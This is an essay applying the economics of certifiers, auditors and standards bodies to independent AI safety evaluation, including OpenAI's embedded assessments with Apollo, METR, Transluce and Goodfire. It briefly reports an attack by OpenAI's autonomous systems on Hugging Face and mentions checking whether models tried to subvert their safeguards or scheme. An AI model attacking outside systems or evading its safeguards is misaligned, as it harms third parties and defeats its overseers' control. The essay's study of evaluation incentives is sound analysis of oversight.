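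The certifier would earn half as much if it revealed each product's exact value. Its best fee would still be $50, but only the half of sellers whose products are worth at least $50 would pay it. Lizzeri's monopolist therefore reveals as little as it can. If some products have negative value to buyers, it rejects those and gives the rest the same rating.

A second certifier can change this. If it reveals exact values for a fee of $5, the seller of a $90 product keeps $85. Even if the first certifier gave its certificate away, that seller would get only $50 with it. Sellers of the best products leave first. This lowers the average value of the products that carry the uninformative certificate, so sellers of the next-best products leave too. Competition can lead to nearly full disclosure at very low fees.

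This result holds only if buyers know what each certifier reveals, can see which sellers have no certificate, and assume the worst about those sellers.

### Shopping for the best result

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assumed more trusting buyers. The certifiers in their model are honest but imprecise credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. A seller can collect several ratings and publish only the best, and investors take that rating at face value.

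Certification shopping, choosing whichever certifier is likely to give a favorable result, does more damage when a product is complicated and honest certifiers disagree about it. Suppose a bond deserves a score of 60, and each rating agency's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A seller that publishes its only score averages 60. A seller that picks the better of two scores averages about 66, and one that picks the best of three averages about 68, even though no agency has inflated its score. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the best of three would average less than 62. AI models are also complicated, and honest certifiers can disagree about them, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

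*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) also drops the assumption that rating agencies are honest. (This is Joel Shapiro, not the Carl Shapiro who wrote about standards wars.) An agency in the model can knowingly overrate a bond, at the risk of losing its reputation if the bond fails. The issuer sees the rating before paying for it, and the rating stays private if the issuer declines it. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others allow for the agencies' incentives. Two agencies can serve this market worse than one, because the issuer gets a second chance at a good rating. Agencies have the most to gain from inflating ratings during booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and fewer bonds fail.

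| | Lizzeri | Skreta and Veldkamp | Bolton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiers | Measure perfectly and keep to a disclosure rule | Honest but imprecise | May knowingly inflate |
| Buyers | Assume the worst about anything without a certificate | Take published ratings at face value | Some trusting, some not |
| Bad results | A missing certificate counts against the seller | The seller can hide them | The seller can decline to buy them |
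| Effect of more certifiers | Can lead to full disclosure | More inflation, especially for complicated products | Can make the market less efficient |

Bolton and colleagues found that the problem would shrink greatly if issuers had to pay before they saw the rating and agencies had to publish every rating they produced.

Customers for AI systems resemble the trusting investors more than Lizzeri's suspicious buyers. A hospital that reads a favorable report doesn't know whether the developer consulted two other evaluators first. It also can't treat silence as a warning, because most developers are silent about most tests. A public register in which developers listed each outside evaluation before it began would probably help the hospital more than another evaluator would.

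Competition can also weaken a certifier's incentive to be honest. Suppose a rating agency can earn $1 million by overrating a bond, with a 10% risk that the bond fails and the agency loses all its future business. If that business is worth $15 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million, and the agency is better off rating the bond honestly. If a new rival takes half of the business, the expected loss falls to $750,000, and overrating becomes profitable.

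### Credit ratings and car inspections

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until Fitch grew into a serious third competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch's market share grew at different rates. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch's share grew more. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share was associated with an average rating between a tenth and a half of a step higher, where one step is the difference between, say, A and A+.

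Besides rising slightly, the ratings tracked the market's pricing of the bonds less closely and became worse at predicting defaults, as would be expected if they were inflated. Such a small rise alone might only have meant that companies had become safer.

However, the Fitch case is at best suggestive, because Fitch didn't enter industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings after accounting for unmeasured differences between industries.

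The evidence on who pays is more consistent. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers, and that S&P's ratings rose to match once it charged them too. Han Xia found in a 2014 article that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to cover the same companies. A new competitor may therefore raise or lower standards depending on who pays it.

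Car inspection is a harsher case, because the customer gains almost nothing from an accurate result. Drivers in New York State take their cars to private garages for emissions tests. The state limits the price, which leaves garages little room to compete on it, so they competed on the result instead. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, even after adjusting for differences between the cars. These garages were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. New garages seem to have used leniency to attract customers.

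A developer is in much the same position when a danger mostly threatens people who aren't its customers, although it wants to hear about faults that would annoy those who are.

### Changing who hires the auditor

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a randomized experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to submit regular environmental audits, and the factories had always chosen and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for 233 randomly chosen factories out of 473 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

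For those 233 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Technicians went back to repeat about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly when the central fund was paying, so incompetence can't explain the difference.

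The factories' average pollution then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator could punish those factories severely, so an honest report was a threat to them.

Because the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, it can't separate their effects. Repeat checks would be the easiest to copy for AI. Repeating a random fifth of a $9,500 run of AISI's cyber tasks, for example, would cost about $1,900 plus staff time. Central payment would need somebody, such as a public overseer, to collect and distribute the money. Random assignment would be harder, because only a handful of organizations can examine a frontier model closely and they have different specialties, so a random draw could send biologists to test a model for scheming.

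A repeat check also catches only errors in what the auditor measured. In Gujarat, a technician could climb the same chimney and take the reading again. But if an AI developer showed its evaluator the wrong version of a model, a second evaluator with the same access would confirm the wrong result.

### Licensed laboratories

Computer security certification is a closer parallel to AI evaluation. The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, and many governments accept each other's certificates. Government bodies approve the testing laboratories, but the vendor chooses one and pays it. The vendor usually also drafts the document that lists the threats its product should withstand. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) argues that vendors have a strong incentive to look for the laboratory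 that will give them the least trouble.

One of their examples is the terminals that read bank cards and PINs in British shops. In 2008, Murdoch, Anderson and their colleague Saar Drimer showed that someone could tap a widely used terminal with a bent paper clip and record the details needed to copy a customer's card. The banking industry had described such terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but they had never been certified under it, and the public could not read the evaluation reports.

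This is a case study by critics who broke the terminals themselves, so it can't establish how often approved laboratories miss such flaws. It does suggest that approving the laboratories isn't enough while vendors choose among them. What is tested can also matter as much as who tests it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives a similar example from New York City, where a 2021 law requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

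### The terms at OpenAI

Some AI evaluators already work without a fee. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The nonprofit research lab Transluce is also taking no pay for its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, a review that starts in December 2026. OpenAI covers only the computing costs, equipment and office space, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

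The review is one of four that OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The other evaluators are Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. "Embedded" means that the evaluators work inside the company instead of testing a finished product from outside.

Even an unpaid evaluator might go easy on a company that could buy it one day. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. But turning down that much money is stronger evidence of a preference for independence than most organizations can offer. Mowshowitz's more practical objection is that Goodfire's project looks like contract work, since its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

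The four reviews follow a much larger promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he made the promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

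Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Many signatories work for evaluators, including Transluce and METR, so they had both experience of the problem and an interest in the outcome. The letter sets five conditions, and OpenAI's later terms meet some of them better than others.

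| The letter's condition | The terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators, with no payment that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends |
| Several evaluators, free to report disagreements | Four organizations, each with its own subject |
| Public findings, with redactions only for a few listed reasons and for a limited time | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
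| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| The same access as highly privileged employees | OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's |

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas of work and seven principles. One area is the "safety case", a structured argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Each claim in the argument should include the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits, so that an outsider can more easily prove it wrong. Assessors would also check whether OpenAI's staff kept to those conditions.

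The principles also let developers request redactions and give them time to fix problems before an assessor publishes its findings. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit before it is fixed, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a company trained a model months ago.

Companies have already had some control over what evaluators publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

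Apollo's terms restrict OpenAI as well as Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, according to an Apollo statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined.

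Such disclosures let readers reason like Lizzeri's suspicious buyers. Someone who knows that OpenAI withheld a set of training records can assume the records contain bad news. But the reader has to see the list of refusals first, and a busy customer may read only the summary.

### What companies do with the findings

An honest report protects nobody if the company ignores it. Before its own pilot began, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

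The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and classified 211 as evidence of a credible safety hazard in a particular model or developer, of which 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate response from the company to 154 of those 179 findings (86%).

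They counted a response only if the company publicly described a particular step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed a fault would count as having done nothing, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower than 86%. Evaluators could find out how much lower by repeating the original tests on later models.

The Belfer Center study found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those led to binding action. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors' reports went to a regulator with enforcement powers, and the worst polluters cut their pollution. Better incentives for AI evaluators might therefore make their reports more accurate without making models much safer.

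### Why access can matter more than fees

Access determines what an evaluator can find. Outside evaluators used to get a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might do damage inside the company before outsiders can test it.

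Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, one of which has a dangerous fault. An honest, unpaid evaluator who examines one version at random and catches 90% of the faults there will find this fault 9% of the time. A less honest evaluator with the same detection rate examines nine of the ten versions but, to please its client, keeps quiet about a third of what it finds. It will still report the fault 54% of the time. If the company knows which version is faulty and chooses which one the honest evaluator examines, it can reduce that evaluator's chance of finding the fault to zero.

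Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which is harder to replace than funding. Donors or governments can pay an evaluator's salaries, but only OpenAI can provide OpenAI's training records. If a developer stopped paying an evaluator after a critical report, it would look like punishment, but it can restrict the evaluator's access and describe this, sometimes truthfully, as a security precaution. Losing one company also matters more to an evaluator of frontier models, which has perhaps half a dozen to study, than losing one driver does to a New York garage with thousands of others to serve.

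This gives even an unpaid evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that involves broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating access for that assessment while it writes its report on the pilot.

Evaluators need access to a company's people as well as its models, because outsiders often don't know which documents to ask for. On October 9, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that it dismissed them for raising safety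 concerns or speaking out.

The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. NPR reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

Public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator the information it needs, especially if the rule is broad. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff know that a colleague who worked closely with evaluators lost his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

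The November pilots limit such conversations in advance. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

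By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and objected to an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. The scope matters because Apollo had planned to check, among other claims, that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, and examining one part of one model's training could not establish that.

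Evaluators can sometimes test a model without its developer's permission. METR has published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with no involvement from the companies that make them, which is possible because anyone can download those models. But downloading a model doesn't give evaluators access to its training records or the developer's staff.

Evaluators also have some leverage. A developer that wants people to believe its safety claims needs a respected evaluator behind the report, and Apollo's complaint made the news less than three weeks after the pilot began. If many more evaluators entered the market, they might catch more faults between them, but each would be less able to refuse poor terms because a developer could more easily replace one that complained.

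Evaluators could protect themselves by agreeing on minimum terms and turning down work that falls short. The AI Evaluator Forum has published such a standard, AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Refusing poor conditions is harder than documenting them, though. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had said the terms of its pilot did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but Apollo took part anyway. It may well have been right to think that it would learn more inside OpenAI than outside. Any evaluator facing the same choice alone has the same reason to accept.

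## Committees, rival certificates and the choice between them

Developers can send people to a committee to choose a standard instead of leaving the choice to the market. The committee compares the proposals and tries to agree on one before anybody has invested heavily in a losing proposal. Committees write quality standards as well as compatibility standards. According to Farrell and Simcoe, compatibility accounts for about 43% of American National Standards, and much of the rest concerns safety and performance measurement.

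### Why consensus takes so long

Formal standards bodies work by consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important interest. ISO could approve a draft with the support of two-thirds of its participating members if the committee had tried to resolve every negative vote (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009, *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*). A determined minority can therefore cause long delays. Companies rarely pay each other to give way, partly because antitrust authorities might object.

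The International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's counterpart for electrical standards, reported in 1991 that a standard took 87 months to develop on average. By 1999 it was finishing a fifth of its standards in less than three years. Even three years is slow for AI. Models mastered the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in eight months, and at that pace they could master about ten such tests in 87 months.

Committee work is also expensive. A 2002 estimate put the cost to a medium or large company at $50,000 a year for each standards organization it joined, and by 2003 Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150. Companies with a product to protect are more willing to pay, and consumers seldom attend meetings.

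In *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared a committee, where companies negotiate before committing, with a market, where one company commits and hopes others will follow. They found that the committee is slower but more likely to produce agreement, and that it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed.

An invented example shows why. Two developers prefer different evaluation protocols. If both adopt the same one, the developer that prefers it gains $10 million and the other gains $6 million, but if they adopt different ones, neither gains anything. Each round of delay reduces the gains by 10%. In the market, either developer can commit to its own protocol in any round, and the other then adopts that protocol unless both committed in the same round. On the committee, each developer holds out or concedes in each round, and if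 both concede, they toss a coin to choose the protocol. The table assumes that each developer chooses its moves at random, with probabilities such that neither could expect to gain more by changing its strategy.

| | Market | Committee | Coin toss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Chance of ending with two protocols | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected gain for each developer | $5.4 million | $6.3 million | $8 million |

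Farrell and Saloner also studied a mixture, in which companies negotiate but can still go ahead alone. This improved on the committee because the option of acting alone speeds up the process, while the talks make a split less likely. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, expresses a similar idea in its informal motto, "rough consensus and running code".

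The coin toss does best in this example because the two protocols are equally good. When they differ in quality, holding out can help select the better one. In Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 model, each side knows only how good its own proposal is, and they fight a war of attrition in which both lose by waiting until one gives up. A side with a weak proposal gives up sooner because it would do fairly well under a rival's better standard. The better proposal therefore wins, but the losses from delay can exceed the benefit of getting the better standard.

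The next table applies their formulas to proposals whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. It shows the average quality of the winning proposal, marked down for the time lost.

| Sponsor's gain from winning, compared with the loser's gain | Hold out until one side concedes | Coin toss at the start | Neutral member breaks the deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67 | 50 | 67 |
| Twice as large | 53 | 50 | 57 |
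| Three times as large | 46 | 50 | 55 |

The neutral member knows nothing about either proposal. It waits until the weakest ones are withdrawn, then chooses at random between those that remain. In the middle row, it waits until any proposal with a quality below 33 would have been withdrawn. A government agency or a large customer could do this job by setting a deadline.

In the model, improving a proposal that is going to lose anyway does harm, because its sponsor holds out for longer.

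The model also assumes that both sides would rather have either standard than none, which may not be true in AI. A developer that already sells its systems without a common standard may lose little by waiting, while a small evaluator that needs clients loses income every month. The developer could then outlast the evaluator even if its own protocol is worse. The model also counts only the two sides' gains, so the "better" standard is the one that is better for them, not necessarily for anyone else.

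Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, found that commercial interests slowed standard setting at the IETF. He studied the years from 1993 to 2003, as the internet became a business, and measured the share of participants who came from private companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. For comparison, he used documents that the same committees published through the same process but did not endorse as standards. Companies had much less to fight over in these documents.

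Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days of work on a standard. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. Standards proposed by academic and nonprofit authors took three to six months longer still, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions. Companies may have been drawn to the topics that were hardest to agree on, so commercial rivalry might not explain the whole delay.

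Committees can speed up their work in ways that may weaken a safety standard. A committee can start before companies have committed to rival designs, although nobody may know yet which test works. It can also settle the easy parts and leave the rest as "vendor-specific options". A committee on AI evaluation might agree on a report's layout within months but let each developer choose the settings that determine rigor, such as the token cap and the pass mark.

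### How TCP/IP beat OSI

The best-known defeat of a formal committee came in computer networking. In the late 1970s, computer industry representatives began planning Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of standards for connecting computers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, the internet as people know it would never have appeared if the plan had worked.

OSI's designers agreed on a reference model by 1984, and many European governments and the US Department of Commerce required compliance with it. In 1990 the United States published a purchasing specification that called for OSI protocols in government networks.

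Meanwhile, engineers were using a rival set of protocols, TCP/IP, which the US Department of Defense had developed with university researchers in the 1970s. The department adopted TCP/IP as its standard in the early 1980s, and computer companies built it into their operating systems. It spread while the OSI committees were still finishing their standards, and was dominant by the mid-1990s.

The slowness of committees seems to be only part of the reason OSI lost to TCP/IP. *OSI* (Chiappa, 2013), a reply to that history on an internet history mailing list, accepts the account as accurate but says it concentrates too much on the standards process. TCP/IP also had more users early on, which gave it a stronger network effect. Government support helped too, since a government department had paid for the technology and then required its own staff to use it.

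AISI's Inspect software has some of the same advantages, because testers can use it today while committees discuss what a test should contain. But running code showed network engineers whether a message arrived, while a safety evaluator can see that a test ran and produced a score but not whether it missed a danger. Early use is therefore a much better guide to which software is convenient than to which protocol is rigorous.

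### The friendliest endorser that users believe

A company that dislikes one committee can often take its proposal to another. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyzed how companies make this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. A company can also shop for an auditor to grade its work, but forum shopping can determine which standard that auditor applies.

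In their model, a sponsor picks an endorser, the endorser studies the proposal and approves or rejects it, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Endorsers differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's interests. A friendly endorser, which gives them more weight, is likely to approve the proposal, but users find its approval less convincing. The sponsor does best by choosing the friendliest endorser whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the proposal.

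Suppose that, based on what they already know, customers expect a new protocol to leave them $4 million worse off. Its hidden quality could raise or lower that figure by up to $10 million, with every amount equally likely. An endorser that approves only protocols whose hidden quality is at least −$2 million gives customers just enough confidence to adopt one, because approved protocols have an average hidden quality of $4 million, which offsets the expected loss. The sponsor then has a 60% chance of approval.

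Weaker proposals need stricter endorsers. If customers expect a protocol to cost them only $1 million, its sponsor can use a lenient endorser that would approve it 90% of the time. A protocol they expect to cost them $8 million needs an endorser so strict that the chance of approval is only 20%. Sponsors of weak proposals may also have to make concessions to customers, such as giving up license fees. A concession worth $3 million to customers would let the sponsor of the $8 million protocol use a more lenient endorser and raise its chance of approval from 20% to 50%.

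Lerner and Tirole concluded that regulation can't improve on the sponsor's choice when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation of attractive standards makes society worse off. This is a strong argument for leaving companies free to choose, but it depends on users knowing how strict each endorser is. If a hospital can't tell a demanding certificate from an easy one, the developer can choose the easiest. Users in the model also judge a standard by what it does for them, so an endorser could satisfy every customer while ignoring the danger to bystanders.

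Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the theory on 59 organizations, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each organization's friendliness to sponsors from 0 to 4, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority, and dating from after 1995. They then recorded the concessions each organization demanded, such as free licenses for patents or binding settlement of disputes.

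As predicted, friendlier organizations demanded fewer concessions, with a correlation of −0.53. Organizations that required free licenses had an average friendliness score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the rest. The relationship was stronger in fields with many competing organizations. This is consistent with the theory, because a friendly organization with few rivals may have to demand large concessions to make its approval credible.

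The evidence that better proposals go to friendlier endorsers is weaker. Chiao and colleagues had no direct measure of a proposal's quality, so they used the maturity of standards in the same technical field as a proxy. Their sample also left out organizations that had already failed, and only about five of the organizations in it (roughly 9%) required free licenses.

Sponsors can create a forum as well as choose one. The Blu-ray and HD DVD camps each set up an organization to promote their own format, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would give the largest developers their own body. By this theory, they would still have to make it strict enough for customers to trust, but customers might trust it because of the famous names behind it.

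### Rival labels for wood

Forest certification is probably the closest precedent for rival AI safety labels. A shopper can't tell from a plank how the loggers treated the forest, and much of the benefit of careful logging goes to people who never buy the wood.

Environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. The American forest industry's trade association responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), and European forest owners launched a third program, PEFC, in 1999. PEFC endorses national programs instead of writing one standard for every country, and it endorsed SFI in 2005. Landowners who found FSC's rules too demanding could therefore get a different green label.

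Christine Overdevest's *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010) gives the optimistic account. Environmental groups and others repeatedly published comparisons of forest certification programs, and the embarrassment pushed the industry-backed programs to raise their requirements. SFI, for example, began with companies reporting on themselves and later brought in outside auditors.

Devin Judge-Lord, Constance McDermott and Benjamin Cashore complicate this account in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (2020). They distinguish how many issues a standard covers from how specifically it tells a company what to do. A program can add a chapter on wildlife, for instance, without limiting logging near a nest. They found that FSC and SFI had both become stricter in some respects but had not converged. A customer who saw only that both standards had grown could easily have missed the remaining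 gap.

In forestry, rivalry seems to have raised the weaker standard, but not to the level of the stronger one. However, both studies mainly compare rules, and stricter rules don't guarantee healthier forests. It is also hard to know how strict FSC would have become if landowners had no easier label to choose.

Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon address that last problem in *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), which models one label from an environmental group and another from industry. They found that the environment can be worse off with both labels than with the environmental group's label alone, even if both are perfectly accurate. The industry label attracts some companies that would otherwise have none, but it also gives others an easier alternative to the environmental group's label.

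The net effect of adding an easier label depends on how many companies switch to it from the strict one and how many adopt it that would otherwise have no label. Suppose 30 sawmills adopt a strict label when it is the only one available, and each prevents 10 units of damage, for a total of 300. An easier label then appears that prevents 4 units per sawmill, and 15 of the 30 switch to it. The total falls to 290 if 20 new sawmills also adopt the easier label, and rises to 370 if 40 do.

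A light AI safety certificate could likewise do some good if it reached developers that now do almost no testing, but it would do harm if it mainly gave careful developers a cheaper way to satisfy the same customers. The forestry evidence suggests that someone outside the industry has to keep comparing the certificates in detail, including the settings a customer wouldn't think to check.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

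ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the formal AI standard that a business customer is most likely to come across. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies and routines a company uses to run its AI work. The company must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier can then check that the system exists and that staff follow it.

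The standard doesn't set a minimum score for models or specify dangers they must not pose. A company whose model resists nearly every attempt at misuse and a company whose model is easy to misuse could both earn the certificate, as long as each followed a suitable process. (AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, also involves testing the product.) Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned ISO/IEC 42001 certification. That is useful to a customer who wants to know whether somebody at the company is responsible for AI risk, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with Claude.

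Good management may still lead to safer products. The best guide is ISO 14001, an older standard that applies the same approach to environmental management and sets no pollution limits of its own. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) that certified American facilities complied better with air pollution law. Better-run facilities may be more likely to seek certification, so Potoski and Prakash used statistical methods to try to separate that effect from the effect of certification itself.

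Certification doesn't guarantee that a facility applies the standard thoroughly. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) found that certified facilities differed in how thoroughly they applied ISO 14001. The facilities that applied it well had better environmental results, although customers saw the same certificate in either case.

Any benefit may also be harder to reproduce in AI. A factory manager who wants to cut emissions can measure them at the chimney, and American factories already faced legal limits and inspections. An AI company could follow an excellent procedure for reviewing its test results even though the tests missed the danger. ISO/IEC 42001 is better suited to identifying companies with no process than to finding flaws in a process that looks complete.

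### Europe's delayed standards

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, but leaves many technical details to standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 30, 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, took on the work.

The committee missed that deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that won approval in the public consultation could skip the usual final vote. The first draft reached public consultation that same month. It covered quality management, so it was again a standard for how a company works.

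A small drafting group can break a deadlock as a neutral member would, but its members may have interests of their own. Skipping a vote saves months but removes the last chance for a poorly funded participant, such as a consumer group, to object to a weak requirement.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act to delay them until it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

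There is a good case for more time, because companies can hardly comply with details that nobody has written. But in a war of attrition, tying the start date to the committee's progress rewards participants who would rather not have the rules, since each month of disagreement postpones the cost of complying. The final dates limit how much they can gain by holding out. A fixed start date would remove that reward, but companies might then have to comply before the standards were finished.

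## Industry bodies that set rules for their own members

While Europe's committees are still working, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body to set safety standards for the most powerful AI models. Companies in other dangerous industries have also tried to regulate themselves. Most observers consider the American nuclear industry's attempt a success, but the best-known study of the chemical industry's attempt found no evidence that it made members pollute less.

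### Why rivals agree to strict rules

In 1984 a pesticide plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide leaked poisonous gas in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies with no connection to the plant also lost public trust. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when its members fail to control themselves. Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and the government already saw as unsafe or untrustworthy.

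An invented example shows how a shared reputation can make strict rules profitable. Five AI developers can each run a strict test for $60 million a year, which lowers the developer's yearly chance of a major accident by one percentage point. An accident at any developer would cost all five $2 billion each in lost customers and new regulation. A developer that tests alone pays $60 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million, so none does. If all five test, each pays $60 million and avoids an expected loss of $100 million.

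| Developers that test | Net gain for each one that tests | Net gain for each one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40 million | – |
| 4 | $20 million | $80 million |
| 3 | $0 | $60 million |
| 2 | −$20 million | $40 million |
| 1 | −$40 million | $20 million |

A developer that stops testing comes out $40 million ahead no matter how many others test, because it saves $60 million and loses only $20 million of protection. The agreement will survive this free riding only if breaking the rules costs a member more than $40 million. It also needs at least four of the five developers to leave its members better off, because three testing without the other two only break even.

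Even a perfectly enforced agreement would require less testing than the public needs. Reducing the risk of an accident by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the five developers together. If an accident would also do $20 billion of harm to outsiders, the same reduction is worth another $200 million to those outsiders. The developers would reject a further test that cost $150 million and reduced the risk by one more point, even though it would be worth $300 million to everyone combined.

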